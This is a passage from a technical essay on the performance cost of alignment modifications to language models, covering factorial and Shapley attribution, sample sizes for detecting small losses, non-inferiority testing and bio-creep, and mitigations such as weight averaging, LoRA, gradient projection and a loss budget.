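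Adding up the five average effects explains 92% of the variation between Liu's combinations. Liu concludes that developers can assess each component independently. That seems too optimistic, because tools alone account for most of the variation, so the fit is weak evidence about the smaller effects. For example, adding reflection to tools lowered the score by 0.072 on the 8-billion-weight model in the single run, but raised it by 0.072 on the 70-billion-weight one.

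Fractional designs save work by testing only a balanced selection. With three components, a developer could test A, B, C and ABC and skip the other four versions. The effect of safety training is then the average loss with it minus the average loss without it:

(1.0 + 2.6) / 2 − (0.4 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.35

This is close to the 1.25 from the full design. For the filter, the same calculation gives 0.85 instead of 0.55, which wrongly puts it ahead of the instruction at 0.75. The extra 0.30 comes from the interaction between safety training and the instruction. These four versions don't separate that interaction from the effect of the filter, a problem statisticians call aliasing.

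Larger designs can separate the important effects. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested eight of the 16 combinations of four components, chosen so that no component's individual effect was mixed with a two-way interaction. In this type of design, called resolution IV, one pair's interaction can still be mixed with another's. A resolution V design also separates the two-way interactions from each other, as *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains, but may mix them with interactions among three or more components. For ten components, the standard designs require 32 versions at resolution IV and 128 at resolution V.

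*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used a resolution V design to study five changes to the architecture and training of a small language model. The same design would also work for alignment modifications. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 possible models, each with two random seeds, and measured how well they predicted new text. The large gains mostly added up, with small interactions that appeared again in the repeated runs.

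One of the five changes, a gate on the attention layers, improved the baseline by 0.019 on its own. Averaged over the 16 combinations, its effect was too small to tell from noise. Yet Sengupta points out that removing the gate from the full model might still make it worse, since the design did not test that version. A developer who plans to remove a component should test the stack without it.

The second seed also mattered because, with only one run per combination, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, and that estimate was about six times too high. With that estimate, Sengupta would have missed one of the four real gains and all the interactions.

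Testing many interactions also produces false alarms. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four additions to a system that looks up documents before it answers. One retrieval feature raised quality by 0.29 alone but by only about 0.06 when the system also checked its finished answers. Testing one addition at a time would have missed this overlap. But the overlap was the only one of eleven interactions to stand out, and it shrank when other AI models judged the answers, so the paper calls it suggestive.

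### Dividing the loss with Shapley values

In the example, the full factorial averages sum to 2.50, while the total loss is 2.6. Shapley values always sum to the total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide what a group of players gains by cooperating. For a stack, the method adds the components in every possible order and averages the loss each one adds.

| Order of adding | Safety training (A) | Instruction (B) | Filter (C) |
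|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A, C, B | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| B, A, C | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B, C, A | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C, A, B | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| C, B, A | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1.28 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Each row sums to 2.6, and so do the averages before rounding. The order here is only a way of counting, and the output filter still runs last in every version that has one.

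The general formula groups together the orders in which the same set S comes before component i:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ L(S ∪ {i}) − L(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. *Compositional RL* (2026) explains the weight in the first bracket as the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three components, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single component and 1/3 for the pair.

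Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. For a stack, they say that:

- The shares sum to the total loss.
- Two components with the same marginal loss in every set get equal shares.
- A component that never changes the score gets zero.
- If the quality measure is the sum of two tests, a component's share is the sum of its shares on each test.

An undetectable watermark adds negligible loss to any set of modifications, so under the zero rule its share is practically zero. The developer can leave it out of the experiment without noticeably changing the other shares, which halves the number of versions to test.

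Exact Shapley values require all 2ⁿ versions, but a developer can estimate them from a random sample of orders. Twenty random orders of ten components would need at most 182 versions.

### Why an average over orders is not a cause

Removing safety training from the product raises the score by 1.7 points, and adding it to the baseline lowers the score by 1.0. The Shapley value, 1.28 points, doesn't match the effect of any change the developer could make. It averages these two results with results from versions that nobody would release, such as a model with an output filter and no safety training.

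*Feature Importance* (2023) raises this objection for statistical models, where the method averages over every subset of the inputs. Most of the resulting models are poor, and *Feature Importance* questions whether an input's behavior in them matters. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that some subsets should not count, and that counting them can give a relevant input a value of zero.

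A component's average effect can hide a loss in a particular combination. In Liu's agents, adding reflection to tools, the best simple agent, lowered the score by 0.040 over ten runs. Yet reflection's Shapley value, which averages its effect across combinations, was +0.004, which suggests that it made almost no difference.

The shares also depend on what counts as one component. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a duplicated input. In the earlier stack, safety training alone loses 2 points, a filter alone loses 1 and the two together lose 5, so the Shapley values are 3 for safety training and 2 for the filter. If the developer adds a backup copy of the filter that blocks exactly the same answers, the outputs don't change, but safety training's share rises to 3.33 and the two filters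 split the remaining 1.67.

One response is to average only over realistic orders, as *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes for cases where some inputs cause others. If safety training always comes before the instruction and the filter, the three shares become 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6. Safety training then looks no worse than the instruction because it is no longer assigned any of the loss from interactions. Kumar and colleagues consider the method's dependence on prior assumptions a significant limitation.

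Shapley values can still be useful. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies them to the parts of AI agents and reports that parts with high values consistently gave predictable gains when combined. They are also a reasonable way to divide a loss among the teams responsible for different components, but the removal figures are better for deciding what to remove.

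### How many questions does it take?

Real measurements contain errors, and small losses need very large tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions, which in simplified form is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and V is the variance of the difference between the two versions' scores on one question. The two z values depend on the rates of false alarms and misses the developer accepts. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real loss (the test's power), they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

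Suppose a component lowers accuracy from 80% to 79.5%. If each version answers a different set of questions, V is the sum of the two variances, 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.795 × 0.205, or about 0.323. Dividing V by 0.005² and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 100,000 questions per version.

A paired test gives both versions the same questions. Most answers stay right or stay wrong, so they add no noise. If 5% change, V is about 0.05 and the test needs only about 16,000 questions. Around 800 answers would then change, 440 for the worse and 360 for the better. If the component did no harm, about 400 would go each way, and McNemar's test calculates how likely chance is to produce an imbalance this large.

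Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied this test to compressed language models in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. They detected a 0.3-point drop in one version of Llama 3.3 70B using about 20,000 questions. By their formula, a test of that size would miss a drop that small about a third of the time.

Even harmless changes alter some answers. Kübler and colleagues reran an identical model, and also tried it with different software and hardware. From 1.3% to 2.8% of the answers switched between right and wrong, with no significant loss of accuracy. So the number of changed answers isn't a good measure of harm.

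They also found a compressed 70-billion-parameter model whose accuracy fell from 57% to 18%. When they spot-checked it in different serving software, accuracy fell much less, which pointed to a bug in the first program. Compression therefore did not cause the whole 39-point loss.

The common benchmarks are too small to trace a loss to one component. If 5% of answers change, the smallest fall that can be reliably detected with the 500 questions of MATH500 is about 2.8 points. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons between compressed and full models routinely have too little power. The total loss is much easier to measure. If ten components each lower the score by 0.5 points and their losses add up to 5 points, fewer than 500 questions would be enough to detect the total, even if 15% of the answers changed. A developer could therefore know that the stack causes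 a loss without knowing which component is responsible.

Several complications increase the numbers:

- Ten tests with a 5% false-alarm rate have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if they are independent. Dividing the 5% among the ten tests raises the requirement from 16,000 to about 27,000 questions.
- An interaction compares four versions instead of two. If their errors are independent, detecting an interaction of a given size takes twice as many questions per version as detecting a single loss of that size.
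- Groups of related questions contain less information than the same number of independent ones. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. That corresponds to about nine times as many questions.

Miller advises asking each question several times. In an example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose result never changes, which nearly halved one large benchmark while keeping most of the useful questions.

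Adding more test questions does not remove the random variation between training runs. If two models trained with the same recipe typically differ by 0.4 points, then to detect a 0.5-point loss caused by safety training, the developer needs several runs with it and several without.

### Showing that a loss is small

Developers often want to show that a component does little harm, but finding no significant loss doesn't show this. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that a test with few enough questions can't detect any loss. Developers should instead decide in advance on the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, and check whether the data rule out a larger one.

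Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. It tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by no more than a negligible amount, as Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, put it. Suppose the margin is 1 point, a component appears to cost 0.3 points, and 5% of answers change:

| Questions | 95% confidence interval for the loss | Significant loss? | Within the margin? |
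|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.1 to 1.7 | No | Not shown |
| 12,500 | −0.1 to 0.7 | No | Yes |

Neither test found a loss, but only the larger one shows that any loss is small enough to accept. If a gain would also be a problem, for instance because the developer wants to prove that nothing changed, a second test can rule out a gain larger than the margin.

The test must also be able to detect the harm. A mathematics test would miss over-refusal, for example. *Through the looking glass* explains that insensitivity usually makes an ordinary comparison fail, but can make a non-inferiority trial succeed. European drug regulators suggest including a placebo group where possible. A developer could similarly check that a deliberately damaged version of the model fails the same test.

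A related problem arises when patients don't take their assigned treatment. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch groups, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. Similarly, a filter that is switched off for some of the test questions would appear to harm performance less than it does.

### Ten acceptable changes in a row

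A model's quality can decline even if every change passes a well-designed test. If a developer compares each change with the previous version and allows a loss of 1 point, ten changes can lower the score by 10 points in total. Clinical researchers call this problem bio-creep. A slightly worse drug becomes the standard for the next trial, and the drug accepted in that trial may be slightly worse again.

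Regulators typically want a new drug to keep at least half of the old drug's benefit, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. If trials compared each new drug only with its predecessor, the third replacement might meet that standard with just an eighth of the original drug's benefit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own results, that a limit on the effect of one step doesn't limit the effect that builds up over many.

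*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated this process for diagnostic software. It measured the share of sick patients that the software detects and the share of healthy patients that it clears. Each update lowered one share by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25, and the share that fell alternated from one update to the next. With an allowed loss of 5 points, every update was acceptable when compared with the version before it. But each pair of updates lowered both shares by 1.25 points, so ten updates would lower both by 6.25.

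Comparing each update with all previously approved versions controlled the decline in Feng and colleagues' simulations, without greatly reducing the chance of approving good updates. Comparing each update with the original alone gave the worst results of the policies they tested when the simulated software first improved and then alternately got worse and better, because it allowed updates that undid the earlier gains. *A victim of its own progress* recommends something similar to this comparison with the original for migraine drugs, with margins based partly on the original placebo trials.

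A developer can apply this to a stack of modifications by keeping the original baseline and every released version available for testing. A new safety recipe then has to be acceptable compared with both the best earlier version and the latest one.

### How strong a claim can a developer make?

Claims about what a component costs differ in how many tests they cover. From widest to narrowest, they are:

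1. **The loss is provably negligible on every efficient test.** Among the components discussed here, only undetectable watermarks have such a proof. The claim depends on a cryptographic assumption, a secret key and correct code.
2. **The loss is at most a stated distance.** A bound on the total variation distance also covers tests that nobody has thought of, but only for the prompts on which the bound holds. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) offers a guarantee of closeness for each token, which can become much weaker over a long response.
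3. **The loss lies within a stated interval on named tests.** This is the most that a developer can usually say about safety training, filters and standing instructions. The claim should name the questions, the other components in the stack and the version used for comparison. A removal test on mathematics problems doesn't limit the loss in creative writing, or in next year's stack.

A narrower claim can be more useful than a wider one. A distance of 0.4 allows a loss of up to 40 points out of 100, so a developer would learn more from a well-designed test that puts the loss between 0.1 and 0.5 points. A finding of "no significant loss" is less useful than either, unless the developer also states how large a loss the test could have missed.

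## How can the total be kept small?

The right method depends on how each component reduces performance. The developer can limit how far training moves the weights, or in which directions, and can apply filters and standing instructions only to the requests that need them. The components may still interact, so the developer also needs to set a limit on the total performance loss and test the model with all of them in place.

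### Averaging the weights

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to be helpful and harmless. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. The simplest repair they tried was to average the weights from before the training, θ₀, with the weights from after it, θ:

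(1 − a)θ₀ + aθ

Here a is a number between 0 and 1. The developer can try many values of a without further training. Unlike resampling, averaging adds no computation per answer.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalising changes to the weights, LoRA and several other methods. All of them reduced the reward somewhat while recovering lost abilities, but averaging gave the best trade-off at nearly every setting. It also beat mixing in pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much of that text as RLHF data. They write that this is probably because even that much text covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

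They attribute the success of averaging to the two models relying on partly different features in the layers that both tasks share, so the average can use both sets. The curvature calculation suggests a simpler reason. If the old abilities are best at θ₀, the reward is best at θ, and both fall off with the square of the distance, then the model halfway between them keeps three quarters of the gain in reward and has only a quarter of the loss in ability.

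Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later tested averaging against newer methods in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They made Llama 3.1 8B safer in two stages, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. StrongREJECT measures how safely a model handles harmful requests, and IFEval measures how well it follows instructions that a program can check.

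| Version | StrongREJECT | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary safety training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
| Weights averaged | 83.3 | 62.1 | 70.2 |
| LoRA | 99.9 | 16.8 | 61.2 |
| General data mixed in | 75.7 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| Orthogonal projection (their own method) | 94.5 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

Averaging kept 62% of the safety gain and cut the loss in instruction following from 24 points to 5, which is close to the halfway calculation. But it left the safety score at 83, so a developer who needs a score near 100 would need a method that gives up less safety.

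### Low-rank updates

LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Their shared inner dimension is the rank. If W is 5,000 by 5,000, ordinary training can adjust 25 million numbers, but a rank-1 update adjusts 10,000 and can shift the matrix's output along only one direction.

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used LoRA to train models on DirectRefusal, the training set that lowered a reasoning model's scores by 31 points in tests by Huang and colleagues. On three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights, rank-1 training made answers about as safe as ordinary training did, and reasoning stayed close to its original level. Scores dropped slightly in a few cases, such as the largest model's programming, and rose in others. Updating 16 of the largest model's 48 layers, all from the middle,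 was often enough. Ordinary training had changed most layers in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, rather than one.

The 31-point loss therefore came partly from the training method, not just from the data. However, none of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's benchmarks measures refusals of harmless questions, and training only on refusals might well increase these.

They also explain when the method should work, using a simplified linear model. Let r be the rank of the update, s the number of directions that safety needs, D the effective number of directions that the old ability uses, and C the loss from forgetting that ability completely. If r is at least s, the loss is at most about

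C × (r − s)/D

If a modification uses two more directions than safety needs, an ability spread over 100 directions loses at most 2%, but one spread over four could lose half. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think reasoning is spread over many directions and instruction following over fewer. Consistent with this, LoRA gave a poor trade-off when they made a small instruction-following model safer. It also did badly in the table above, scoring 16.8 on IFEval. But when Sun, Zhang and colleagues used only the preference stage, LoRA scored 59.0 on IFEval, compared with 41.2 for ordinary training. A developer would therefore have to test LoRA on each chat model.

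### Avoiding the directions that other abilities use

The orthogonal method in the table works on the gradient, which gives the direction of each training step. The software computes gradients on small sets of examples for the abilities to be protected, here helpfulness and truthfulness. It then removes from the safety gradient g everything that points along them:

g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the protected gradients. Suppose a network has two weights and helpfulness depends only on the first. If the safety gradient is (3, 4), the training step uses (0, 4).

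This approach kept 88% of the safety gain and reduced the loss on IFEval from 24 points to about 10. In supervised fine-tuning of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, training with it took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect abilities through the inputs to each layer. They run general text through the model, record the inputs K that reach a weight matrix W, and allow only changes Δ for which ΔK = 0. Then

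(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

If this rule holds at every layer, the model computes exactly what it did before on the recorded text. In practice almost no direction is completely unused, so the software treats the least used ones as unused, and the model's computation on that text is only approximately preserved.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of successful attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, and none of seven ability scores fell by more than 0.1 points. On Llama 3 8B, the largest fall in an ability score was 2.9 points, on a test of instruction following. Each training step took 5–8% longer with the constraint than without it. None of the 14 benchmarks in the main comparison measures over-refusal.

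Protection also limits later training. When Niu and colleagues recorded more general text, the model kept its abilities better but became less safe, because fewer free directions remained. A developer who protected the effects of every training stage from all later stages could eventually have too few directions left to teach the model anything new.

### Does orthogonality survive training?

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that staying out of sensitive directions is harder than it looks. They consider a model that is already safe and that someone then trains on a harmless task such as mathematics:

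1. Safety depends strongly on a few directions in the weights.
2. The gradient g of the new task starts out almost perpendicular to these directions, so the first steps do little harm.
3. The gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a time t, the weights have moved by about −tg + ½t²Hg, where H is the Hessian of the new task's training loss. The term Hg can point into the sensitive directions even if g does not.
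4. The movement in those directions then grows with t², and the damage grows with the square of the movement, or t⁴. Early in training, doubling the time would multiply the damage by 16.

The proof covers ordinary training that starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions. If the developer instead projects every step, the projection also removes the harmful part of Hg, and the weights never move along the protected directions. Springer and colleagues reply that the sensitive directions rotate during training, so the developer has to keep updating the projection.

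Sun, Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this. Before safety training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% on SimpleQA, a hard set of factual questions. It scored 1.6% after ordinary preference training, 1.5% with a projection that was never updated, and 3.4% with one recalculated every five steps. The argument therefore counts only against a projection fixed at the start.

Springer and colleagues measured how much safety a model loses in later training, not how much ability it loses in safety training. They fine-tuned two small models and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on a hundred arithmetic problems raised the rating from 1.24 to 3.42 on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 on Llama 3.2 3B. They write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of their LoRA runs left the Llama model at 1.10. The results support the claim that a few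 directions matter most for safety. The experiments did not test the t⁴ law or measure Hg, which would have taken too much computation.

General abilities may be less exposed to this effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive safety and science answers are to changes in the weights, though they do not address the argument directly. The strongest directions accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for safety and 27% for science. After training on 100 harmless examples, the share of harmful requests that a safe model answered rose from near zero to as much as 86%, while science accuracy fell by about 10%.

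Guo and colleagues also found that safety training made the model's safety behaviour about 100 times less sensitive to weight changes in most layers. That fits poorly with the idea that alignment sits in a sharply curved region. Later training on harmless data raised the sensitivity again, mainly near the output. Training on a few safety examples restored the refusals, so a developer who trains a model further after safety training should retest its safety and perhaps repeat a little of that training.

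### Training for several aims together

Developers usually train for one aim after another, and the losses from successive stages combine unpredictably. On Llama 3.1 8B, supervised safety training alone lowered the IFEval score by 10 points and preference training alone lowered it by 26, but using both in sequence lowered it by 24, about 12 points less than the sum of the separate losses. With the same recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, the separate losses were 7 points and 1 point, and the combined loss was 12, about 4 points more than their sum.

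Joint training optimizes for all the aims at every step. Suppose a model has two weights, both at 0, and training for safety alone would move both to 1. The first weight matters nine times as much to an existing ability as to safety, and the second matters nine times as much to safety as to that ability. If training moves the weights to x and y, the ability falls short of its best by 9x² + y², and safety falls short of its best by (1 − x)² + 9(1 − y)².

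| Method | Weights | Ability falls short by | Safety falls short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training last | 1 and 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Halfway average | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Joint training | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Joint training does better than averaging here because it adjusts each weight according to which aim depends on it more. Lin and colleagues got some of the same advantage, and improved their results, by giving different parts of the network their own values of a.

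Real data mixtures don't always work this well. In tests by Niu and colleagues, an equal mix of helpfulness and safety preferences raised Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 7.5% to 15.6% and lowered its score on GSM8K, an arithmetic test, from 75.4% to 63.8%. BFPO, another method that used both kinds of data, lowered the rate of harmful answers to 4.2% and raised the GSM8K score to 78.3%. The methods differ in more than when they train for each aim, so these results don't show whether joint training is better in general. A fair test would compare joint and sequential training using the same data and computation.

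Joint training also makes a performance loss harder to trace, because the developer has no copy of the model saved from just before safety training to compare against. If one aim changes, the developer may also have to repeat the whole run.

### Applying a component only where it is needed

Components outside the weights can be switched on for some requests and off for others. Suppose a standing instruction about medical risks lowers quality by 1 point on every answer. A small classifier could add the instruction only to questions that seem medical. If 5% of questions are medical and the classifier also picks 1% of the rest by mistake, the instruction applies to about 6% of questions, and the average loss falls from 1 point to 0.06. But medical questions that the classifier misses don't get the instruction, and a user who asks only medical questions still gets the full loss in quality.

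Filters can work in stages. A first filter that uses little compute might wrongly flag 5% of harmless requests. A second, more thorough filter could then examine only the flagged requests and clear 90% of the false alarms. The system would block 0.5% of harmless requests instead of 5%, and the filter that uses more compute would run on little of the traffic. But the system would block a harmful request only if both filters caught it. If the first catches 98% of harmful requests and the second catches 95% of those, the system blocks about 93%.

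A developer could also start a watermark only after the first 20 tokens or so. This would leave one-word answers unwatermarked, along with the opening words that often determine whether a model refuses, which is where a fixed key does the most damage. A 200-token text would lose a tenth of its watermark signal. Nobody seems to have tested this with SynthID-Text.

### Removing what another component already does

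A component may have become unnecessary since the developer added it. For example, an old instruction to decline questions about weapons might add no protection once safety training teaches the same behaviour, but it may still make the model refuse questions about history.

A developer can measure what a component adds by counting the harmful requests that only it stops and the harmless requests whose answers only it makes worse. Suppose safety training stops 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and a filter stops 900. If their failures are independent, only 5 requests get past both, so the filter prevents 45 harmful answers. If the filter stops only requests that the model would decline anyway, 50 get through with or without it.

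The test requests should include attempts to get around each component, because a filter that looks unnecessary on ordinary requests may be the only protection when someone tricks the model. The developer should also remove components one at a time and repeat the count after each removal, because two overlapping components can each look unnecessary while the other is in place.

### A budget for losses

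These methods reduce individual losses, but a developer also has to decide how much loss is acceptable in total. One way is to set a budget, as in this example with a ceiling of 2 points on a benchmark:

1. Choose a baseline, such as the model trained only to be helpful, and keep it fixed from one release to the next, so that small losses can't build up unnoticed as in bio-creep.
2. Set the ceiling for the total loss before testing anything.
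3. Give each component a share of the ceiling, and measure its loss alone against that share.
4. Hold back a reserve for interactions.
5. Test the full stack before release.

The shares and the reserve must add up to the ceiling. The figures below are invented.

| | Allowed | First test | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Standing instructions | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
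| Output filter | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Watermark | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Interactions | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

In the first test, each component stays within its share of the allowed loss, but together they exceed the ceiling. Removing the standing instructions recovers 1.2 points, four times the loss they cause on their own, so they must be interacting with another component. The developer finds a line in the instructions that repeats what safety training already teaches and makes the model doubly cautious. Deleting that line reduces the total loss to 1.6 points.

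The measurement must also be precise enough to show that the total loss is below the ceiling. If 8% of the answers change between the baseline and the full stack, a test with 10,000 questions gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 2.2 points, which doesn't rule out a loss above the ceiling. With 40,000 questions the interval is 1.3 to 1.9, and the stack passes. If the measured loss were 1.9, showing that it is below the ceiling would take about 300,000 questions, so a developer should aim well below the ceiling.

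Over-refusal needs a separate budget. Each component needs a minimum level of safety or detectability. Otherwise, a developer could stay within budget by weakening the safeguards until they did nothing.

### What developers have documented

Developers have documented a few of these steps in their own products. For example, OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training, and Google tested its watermark in Gemini.

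The evidence for weight averaging, low-rank training and projections comes from experiments on open models with at most 14 billion weights. Niu and colleagues start from a formal limit on how far general performance may fall. This is close to a ceiling on the total cost, but it applies to only one training stage. They use the projection to try to meet the limit, but do not test the result against a stated limit.

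No developer seems to have published a limit on the total performance loss from its alignment modifications, the share of that loss allowed for each one, or a reserve for interactions between them, so this kind of budget remains a proposal. Companies may set one internally, but outsiders can't tell from a system card how much loss a company was willing to accept.
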